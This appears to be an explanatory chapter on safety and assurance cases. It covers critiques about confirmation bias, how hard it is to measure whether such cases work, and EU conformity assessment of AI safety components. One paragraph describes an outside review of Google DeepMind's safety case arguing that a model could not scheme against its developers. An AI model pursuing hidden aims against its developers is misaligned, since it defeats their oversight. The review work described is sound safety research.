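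Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected more broadly to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes*, a 2014 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them, and that reviewers who follow the argument share the bias. She also thought that regulators would need an impractical level of expertise to judge each argument individually, and that rules based on past experience would work better. In a further message, she argued that a required process avoids the bias because the company does not choose which information to give the regulator (Leveson, 2014).

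Ladkin (2014), in the same *NYTimes* discussion, asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation did not show the same bias, if it was such a big problem. The question is fair, but it is not evidence that those engineers are unbiased. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

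Leveson's alternative is harder to apply to machine learning because it relies on rules based on past experience, which is still limited. The committee behind ISO/PAS 8800 relied on arguments because it thought the technology too varied and fast-changing for detailed rules. Where good rules exist, such as a minimum sample size or a ban on testing with training data, a regulator can impose them and still ask for an argument about the rest.

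Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Comparing industries cannot show what safety cases do, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any regulation. Comparing the same industry before and after a change in the rules would be more informative, provided nothing else important changed at the same time.

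Supporters of assurance cases do not have strong evidence either. Habli and colleagues cite a NASA-commissioned evaluation by Rinehart and colleagues (2017) for the many benefits that supporters claim. Researchers can use a list of claimed benefits to decide what to measure, but it does not show that accidents became rarer. Habli and colleagues point out that most safety activities have the same problem, since nobody has established whether they are effective and worth their cost.

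Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether assurance cases prevent them. Suppose 200 systems have assurance cases and 200 similar ones do not, and each system without one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Over ten years, the systems without assurance cases would have about two accidents in total. If assurance cases halved the risk, the other systems would have about one, and nobody could tell that difference from chance. An experiment with planted design faults would be quicker. Some teams could write assurance cases while others worked through a checklist, and the researchers could count the faults found with each method.

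Until someone has done this, a reviewer should give a team no credit merely for having an assurance case. The best protection against confirmation bias is probably to have people with no stake in the result look for defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how outside reviewers did this for Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers. DeepMind had published the argument, which made the review possible. Using the Assurance 2.0 method, the reviewers found substantive new concerns that affected the argument's scope and how far it could support decisions. The review shows that outsiders can find important gaps in an argument that its own authors thought fit to publish, though one review does not prove that the method makes systems safer.

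### Who assesses in the European Union

For an AI safety component in industrial machinery, the outside reviewer may be a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to check products against EU law. Locherer and colleagues describe three routes under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027:

- The notified body examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then checks that production stays consistent with it.
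- The notified body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality management system.
- The notified body examines the individual machine that the manufacturer wants to sell.

In their account, the AI Act then adds its own checks. The notified body can examine the data sets, ask for further evidence, obtain access to the model and, if the system falls short, require retraining. Finally, the manufacturer signs one declaration of conformity for both laws and attaches the CE mark.

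This procedure may no longer be current, because Locherer and colleagues wrote before July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Manufacturers need to check the amended text to find out whether the December 2027 or the August 2028 date applies to their machine, and whether the combined route still applies.

Although neither law mentions assurance arguments, Locherer and colleagues propose using one, because much of its content matches what the two laws require.

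| Law | What the manufacturer has to document | Where the argument helps |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Methods for assessing and reducing risk | Hazard analysis and the safety claims that follow from it |
| Machinery Regulation | Capabilities and limits of a data-driven safety control | Claims, context and assumptions |
| AI Act | The system's purpose and its place in the wider system | Top goal and context |
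| AI Act | Performance metrics and test procedures | Measurable claims and their evidence |
| AI Act | Risk management throughout the system's life | The development process, with indicators that show whether claims still hold |

The match saves work but gives the argument no special legal status. Under the Machinery Regulation, a product that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Locherer and colleagues report that AI lacks such standards, which complicates assessment. An assurance argument can help a notified body reach a decision, but the body is still free to find it unconvincing.

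Assessors also need new tests. A traditional test of a safety sensor might check whether it detects a black cylinder. A developer could train a neural network to recognise that cylinder perfectly, so passing the test would be little evidence that the network detects people well. Locherer and colleagues suggest that the assessor could build its own representative data set and keep it secret, so that the developer couldn't train the network on it. The assessor would need people who understand both machine learning and the factory, and there may already be too few notified bodies able to assess AI safety components.
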